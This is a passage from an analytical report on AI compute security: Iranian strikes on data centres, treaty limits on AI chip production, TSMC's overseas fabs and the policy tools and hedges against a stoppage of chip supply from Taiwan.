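On 21 July, after the ceasefire had collapsed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Bahrain's authorities had not responded, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026).

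No reliable figure exists for the repair time. In March Amazon said only that it expected a prolonged recovery. In September the Iranian state broadcaster relayed a report that Amazon could not restore its infrastructure in Bahrain or the UAE (PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026)). Iran has an interest in exaggerating the damage, and the report does not separate the effects of the March strikes from those of any later ones.

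The March strikes are good evidence for one premise of MAIM, that a state can put large data centres out of action. Iran did this with drones, against sites owned by one of the world's richest companies. The strikes also support the critics who say that work can move elsewhere, since AWS told its customers to move theirs. But a large training run is much harder to move than a bank's website, because few other sites have enough chips in one place.

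Iran's attacks on American data centres are weaker evidence about deterrence, because Iran was already at war and did not make the attacks conditional on anyone stopping an AI project. Iran's threat in April evidently did not keep the United States from resuming strikes in July. American military power didn't deter Iran's attacks either, although Iran may have thought it had little left to lose.

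The July attack, if it happened, is more relevant to the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. According to Daily Pakistan, Iranian media described the July attack as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. If that was the real motive, the kind of attack Hendrycks and Khoja use as a model led to retaliation against commercial data centres in a third country.

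### Verified limits on chip production

States could instead agree to limit the production of AI chips and verify compliance. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which inspectors would monitor the making of processors and HBM, then track the chips through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council, led by the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone processors by their design and large amount of HBM, so the limits, unlike an attack on a fab, could spare most other products.

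The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth. If chips last five years, replacing the stock expected at the end of 2026 would take about 10 million H100 equivalents a year, roughly a third of what the world produced in 2026. A large part of the industry's capacity would stand idle or make something else. That capacity would be a risk, because if the agreement broke down, plants running at the 2026 rate could double the world's stock in about 20 months.

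Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider a complete halt to the production of new AI chips. It would be easier to check than a limit, because satellites and electricity use can reveal whether a fab is running. They give preliminary ratings of how ready the technology is for each task:

| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Detecting the construction of new fabs | High |
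| Confirming that a fab has shut down | High |
| Inspecting a working fab | Medium |
| Controlling the supply of equipment and materials | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain the required monitoring features | Low |

Barnett and colleagues suggest that halting chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. That seems optimistic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. The world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so the combined growth is nearly eightfold. If production stopped and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year's worth of progress would take nearly two years, and dangerous AI that was five years away would arrive in a little over nine. Algorithms might improve more slowly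 without new chips to test them on, but the delay would reach decades only if their progress slowed a great deal or dangerous AI was already far off.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research and have existing chip clusters inspected. Research is much harder to inspect than a fab. Governments would also have to trust that their rivals had declared all the chips they already owned, and inspections could expose trade and military secrets.

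Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent Taiwan's acceptance of international inspections of its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows the inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chip inspections would be a much bigger concession, because a council on which China had a veto would gain some control over Taiwan's most important industry.

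The United States and China would also have to agree on who got the chips. A halt would leave the United States with about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which Beijing would be reluctant to accept. If the treaty let China catch up, Washington would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would end that lead, and that neither government is currently worried enough about superintelligence to sign it.

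Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would break such a treaty unless threatened with force. The treaty's supporters partly agree. Barnett and colleagues say a single state might impose a halt on production as a last resort, which would presumably require coercion or sabotage if other countries refused. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but let members disrupt a project if those failed. A state that broke the treaty could therefore face much the same attacks as under MAIM, although inspectors would have given its rivals a better idea of what it was building.

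## TSMC's plants in Arizona and other protection against a stoppage

The most direct protection against a stoppage in Taiwan is to make the same chips elsewhere. TSMC's complex in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest such attempt. One fab there is in full production, and TSMC has pledged $265 billion for the whole site. The site can't yet replace Taiwan even on a small scale, because its AI processors have had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

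### What Arizona makes now and what TSMC plans

TSMC's first Arizona fab reached high-volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). The 4-nanometre process belongs to the 5-nanometre family, so the fab can make Nvidia's Blackwell processors but not the newer Rubin ones, which need 3-nanometre lines. TSMC employs 3,500 people at the site, which supplies Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others, according to WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*.

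The best public clue to the fab's output is AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026), which counts only chips for Apple. If each chip measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields roughly 550 good ones, so 100 million chips require about 180,000 wafers a year, or 15,000 a month. That is a little over 1% of the capacity of TSMC's four largest complexes.

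| Arizona site | Process | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometre or newer | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2-nanometre or newer | Site preparation (July 2026) | No firm date |
| Fifth phase | 2-nanometre or newer | Ground broken in December 2026 | No firm date |

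The date for the third fab is the least certain. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that its machines will start to arrive in September 2027, while The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* had given 2026. UDN expects the fab to contribute no earlier than 2028.

President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix*, 2026). He told the crowd that the investment had grown to $365 billion, but TSMC says it is still $265 billion (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). The latest $100 billion of TSMC's total will pay for at least four more fabs and packaging plants. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said he had a plan for them but no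 firm schedule (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

TSMC's second Japanese fab should make 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month from 2028, according to a Taiwanese government filing cited in Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). TSMC's German plant will make older types of chip for cars and industry. A $22.6 billion plant proposed for Texas would not produce anything until 2031 (Downing, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026).

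Most of TSMC's growth is still in Taiwan, where it is building 13 fabs and packaging plants. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports five or six under way overseas. Plants outside Taiwan could have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and plants in the United States could have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below by 2030. These forecasts come from a Taiwanese newspaper cited in Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), so they deserve less weight than the company's own dates.

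### Public money and trade terms

TSMC received up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the US CHIPS Act of 2022, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*. The grants were about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC had pledged before two expansions of $100 billion each. The tax credit for new chip plants may be worth much more. A 2025 law raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment, so TSMC would receive a $35 billion credit on $100 billion of eligible spending.

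The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed that Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and that Taiwan's government would guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States get relief from Section 232 duties, which are national security tariffs. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, a company can import 2.5 times its planned American capacity free of these duties while it is building, and 1.5 times its new capacity once the plant is finished.

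The two quotas let a company supply the same number of chips without paying the duty. Suppose it builds a U.S. plant that can make 100 chips a year. During construction it can import 250 duty-free. Afterwards it can make 100 in the United States and import 150 duty-free, which is again 250. To avoid the duty entirely, a company therefore has to build enough U.S. capacity to make 40% of the chips it sells in the country, and the other 60% could still come from abroad.

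Focus Taiwan reported in January that the deal set no deadline for the $250 billion and that the two sides had not settled the final tariff rates and quotas. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms only that Taiwan will get "preferential treatment". In January Trump also put a 25% tariff on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to the tax news site RegFollower.

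### The cost compared with Taiwan

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and by 3–4 points later. At the company's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $187 billion a year, a reduction of 3–4 points would lower gross profit by $5.6–7.5 billion a year.

This also gives a rough idea of how much more it costs to make chips overseas. If overseas plants bring in a fifth of revenue and lower the overall margin by 3–4 points, their own margins must be 15–20 points below those in Taiwan. TSMC spends a little over 30 cents to make a dollar's worth of chips in Taiwan, so it would spend around 50 cents overseas, roughly one and a half times as much. The estimate covers Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, includes the high costs of starting up new plants, and assumes that customers pay the same price everywhere.

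TSMC can afford the extra cost of its overseas plants, since its gross margin was still 66.4% in the third quarter. The first Arizona fab now contributes to profits, according to Chen, so this protection against a stoppage costs less than the project's early critics feared.

### What Arizona still needs from elsewhere

Packaging is the biggest gap in Arizona. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for its first advanced packaging plant there. Packaging is also short in Taiwan, and Wei said in July that the shortage was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed the possibility of customers using EMIB-T, a rival method from Intel, because they could then buy more of TSMC's wafers. Intel packages chips outside Taiwan, so EMIB-T could also be used to turn Arizona's processors into finished accelerators during a stoppage, but customers would have to design for it in advance.

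Arizona also depends on other countries for HBM, EUV machines and many of its chemicals. A blockade limited to Taiwan would leave most of these supply routes open, but a wider war in East Asia might close those from South Korea and Japan. According to Observer, TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses fewer rare earths to reduce its exposure to Chinese export restrictions, but its talks with suppliers are at an early stage.

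Over a longer period, a shortage of engineers and research capacity would limit Arizona. The site has about 4% of TSMC's staff, and many of its first engineers came from Taiwan. TSMC also starts new processes in Taiwan. It began volume production at 2 nanometres there in late 2025, almost two years before Arizona is due to start at 3 nanometres. If Taiwan were cut off, Arizona could keep running its existing processes, but its planned research centre would have to take over developing new ones, which currently takes five to seven years per generation.

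### How much AI chip demand Arizona could meet

If chip production in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, TSMC's Arizona plants could meet almost none of the demand for new AI accelerators until someone found a way to package their processors. With packaging, their wafers could supply a surprisingly large number of accelerators. A Blackwell accelerator uses two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each, and about 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If two-thirds of them work, each wafer provides enough for 20 accelerators. The 180,000 wafers a year that the Arizona plants seem to make for Apple could therefore supply 3.6 million accelerators. At about 2.3 H100 equivalents each, that would be around a quarter of the AI compute the world added in 2026.

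To reach that quarter, Apple would have to give up all its Arizona wafers, and packaging plants and memory makers outside Taiwan would have to keep pace. The first new accelerators would also take months, because the fab would have to start the wafers from scratch.

By 2030, American plants could cover more of the demand for AI chips during a stoppage. Suppose the United States then has 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and AI chips normally take 86% of such wafers, the share SemiAnalysis expects for 3-nanometre lines in 2027. If all the American wafers went to AI, they would cover 30 ÷ 86 = 35% of normal AI demand. A stoppage in Taiwan would then remove about 65% of new AI chips, compared with 90% today. If compute were still doubling every nine months, a twelve-month stoppage would leave the world's stock 39% below trend, compared with 54% today. This improvement requires enough packaging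 capacity in Arizona and no stoppage in the four years before then.

### Why each firm would rather let others pay

A stoppage in Taiwan would hurt carmakers, phone users and governments as well as TSMC, so TSMC would receive only a small part of the benefit of preventing one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a year-long blockade is 2% in any year and that it would do about $5.9 trillion of damage, based on Bloomberg Economics' estimate. If plants outside Taiwan avoided a tenth of that damage, they would save the world an average of $12 billion a year, nearly twice the roughly $6.5 billion in lost margin that they cost TSMC. But if those plants let TSMC keep a fifth of its revenue in a blockade, its own expected gain would be only about $0.75 billion a year, though it might gain somewhat more by raising prices in the shortage. On these numbers, the plants are worthwhile for the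 world, but TSMC should not build them unless customers or governments give it another reason.

Customers could pay the difference, but each has a reason to wait for the others. If Apple paid TSMC to keep extra lines ready in Arizona, those lines would also ease the shortage for companies that had paid nothing. A contract can reserve chips for whoever pays, as Nvidia's packaging orders do, so free-riding is less of a problem for securing chips than for limiting the wider economic damage. Competition weakens the incentive further. A cloud company that paid for insurance would have higher costs every year, while one that did not would suffer alongside most of its rivals in a stoppage. Stratechery doubts that companies will ever pay much to insure against a geopolitical risk.

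The plants TSMC builds abroad have no spare capacity. Customers have already ordered their output, so using it to replace Taiwan's AI chips would mean taking it from those customers.

### Subsidies, tariffs and purchase commitments

The case for subsidies is that taxpayers would share in the benefit and can pay for the part that no company would. Grants also leave chip prices unchanged. The main objection is that governments may pay for plants that companies would have built anyway. TSMC's $6.6 billion award was less than four weeks of its profit in the third quarter of 2026, and the company has since pledged another $200 billion without comparable new grants. Strong demand and the threat of tariffs seem to explain that pledge better than subsidies do. Wei said government money was "nice to have" but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust mattered most. Other countries also benefit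 from an American plant without paying for it, so governments, like companies, are tempted to wait for others to pay.

Tariffs put the cost on buyers who rely on Taiwan, not on the treasury. If importing from one exposed island creates a risk for everyone, it makes sense to charge for it, and the quotas in the January deal reward companies that actually build. But a tariff can't produce a new fab for at least two or three years. Until Arizona can package its own AI chips, American data centres have few places outside Taiwan to buy them and would mostly pay more. Some might install their chips abroad. A tariff also rewards production in the United States rather than dispersal in general, so a fab in Japan would earn no relief even though a blockade of Taiwan would not close it. Finally, companies need many years to earn back the cost of a fab, and a president can change a tariff in a day.

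Under a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to take a certain amount of a plant's output for years. This addresses the foundry's main fear, an expensive plant with no orders, and the public pays little if the chips are good. It is most useful to foundries that have a working process but few customers. Tesla made such a commitment in July 2025, agreeing to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, mostly from a new plant in Texas. But the commitment shifts the risk to the buyer, which has to accept worse chips or pay for ones it doesn't want if the process disappoints. A government that made the promise would also have to guess years ahead which chips the country would need.

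Subsidies seem best suited to packaging and research in Arizona, because TSMC has the least commercial reason to move that work there. Purchase commitments seem best suited to Samsung and Intel. The case for tariffs is weaker while demand exceeds supply by so much, because American customers are already pressing TSMC to build faster.

### Whether TSMC builds too little

Stratechery argues that the more immediate danger is TSMC's caution about building plants. The company's capital spending was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a rush to build data centres. Almost all of a foundry's costs are in its plants, so it loses heavily if it builds too many. If it builds too few, cloud companies can lose far more sales than it does. Stratechery concludes that TSMC has shifted the risk of misjudging demand to its customers, and that only competition from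 Samsung or Intel would change this, because TSMC would then fear losing business to them.

TSMC has since become bolder, raising its 2026 budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is adding three 3-nanometre fabs, although it has usually stopped expanding a process once it reached its planned capacity, according to TrendForce (2026). Wei said in October that he did not intend to leave business for others (聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*). But he also said demand still far exceeded what TSMC could supply (Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*).

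Wei has a reasonable defence. He said in July that each customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several customers may be planning to win the same business, so their forecasts can add up to more chips than the market will buy.

New fabs would reduce the harm from a stoppage only if some were outside Taiwan, since extra fabs in Hsinchu would stop along with the existing ones. Stratechery's remedy, in which customers turn to Samsung or Intel to get more chips, is therefore attractive as protection too. Those customers would spread their risk even if they disagreed about how likely a war is.

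### Second foundries

| Measure | Protects against | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's overseas plants | A stoppage in Taiwan | Years, for the chips they can make and package |
| Second foundry | A stoppage in Taiwan or at TSMC | Years, if the customer has a design ready |
| Stocks of finished chips | Almost any stoppage | Weeks |
| Defence of the science parks | Missiles, drones and intruders, but not a blockade | Until the defenders run out of interceptors |
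| Insurance | Financial loss, usually excluding war | Up to the limit of the policy |

Unlike TSMC's overseas plants, a second foundry would also protect against a problem inside TSMC, such as malware that spread to all its fabs. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea, and Intel makes them mainly in the United States. Intel also has support from the American government, which took a stake of about 10% in 2025.

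Wei says switching foundries takes about five years from first tests to volume production. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Stratechery also says it takes years. A company that waited for a blockade before calling Intel would probably get its first chips after the blockade had ended. A company that already made a tenth of its chips at Intel could expand production there much sooner, but only if Intel had spare capacity.

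Newcomers are further behind. Elon Musk hopes that Terafab, a chip complex planned by Tesla and SpaceX in Texas, will start volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits this is uncertain. He has talked to TSMC about working together, but each side insists on running any shared plant itself.

Second foundries can share some of TSMC's weaknesses. Samsung also bought much of its helium from Qatar, and every leading-edge fab needs ASML's machines. Second foundries can also fail for reasons unrelated to TSMC, as Intel's fab in Israel did in October 2026.

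### Stocks of finished chips

A stock of accelerators outside Taiwan would help immediately, whatever caused the stoppage, whereas stocks of gas cover only a shortage of that gas and cyber standards only reduce the risk of malware. But leaving finished chips idle is expensive. One month of Nvidia's sales is worth about $32 billion. If chips last five years, always keeping a month's supply in reserve would waste a sixtieth of each chip's life, which costs about $6.4 billion a year. That is close to the estimated cost of TSMC's overseas plants. In a year-long stoppage, the reserve would reduce the compute shortfall by only about three percentage points, compared with about 15 in the 2030 Arizona scenario.

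The reserve would also have to keep growing. AI compute is increasing 2.6-fold a year, so a reserve that covers 30 days of new supply today would cover fewer than 12 days a year from now.

TSMC tries to prevent customers from building such stocks. Wei said in July that the company checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure that its chips don't end up in inventory. This is sensible in a shortage, since other customers could use the hoarded chips. TSMC's own inventory stood at 87 days in mid-2026, but that includes unfinished wafers, and most of it is presumably in Taiwan.

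Unpackaged processor dies would be a much cheaper reserve, because they account for only 13–14% of what the big designers spend on components. They would be useful only with HBM and packaging lines outside Taiwan to finish them. For urgent needs such as defence, a government could also take priority use of chips already in data centres, which would cost far less than stockpiling new ones.

### Defending Taiwan's science parks

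Most of TSMC's fabs are in a few science parks, which makes them easier to guard than a long power line. Guards and access controls can stop intruders, and air defences might stop some drones and missiles. In October 2025 President Lai Ching-te announced T-Dome, a planned air-defence system for the whole island. In a war, Taiwan would have to divide the system's interceptors among the fabs, air bases, ports and cities, and China could keep firing after they ran out.

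Placing an air-defence battery beside a fab could also draw attacks towards a building that might otherwise count as civilian, because the battery is legally a military objective. Even a successful interception nearby could shake the tools or scatter debris. Defending the parks would also not get gas, chemicals or spare parts through a blockade. Physical protection is therefore most useful against deniable sabotage and small attacks, where a few hours of resistance may be enough.

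### Insurance and its war exclusions

Insurance can compensate TSMC for financial losses, as it did after the earthquakes of 2024 and 2025, but it can't replace lost chips. Ordinary property policies also exclude war, because a war over Taiwan would damage thousands of insured businesses in the same week. Insurers can cover a factory fire with premiums from many customers because fires in different factories rarely happen together. Specialist insurers sell cover for political violence, but the sums are small compared with the more than $60 billion that TSMC spends on plants in a single year.

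Insurers cited a war exclusion when they refused the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya, the 2017 malware that Western governments blamed on Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply, and the remaining insurers settled the following year. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from cyber policies, so a chipmaker hit by similar malware today might not be paid.

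Insurers can usually cancel war cover for ships at about a week's notice, and in 2026 it became very expensive in the Gulf. Governments could insure ships bound for Taiwan themselves, which would help to keep fuel arriving during a quarantine. They could also guarantee some of TSMC's losses, much as the United States shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers. That might help the company to rebuild, but its customers would still have to wait years for the new fabs.
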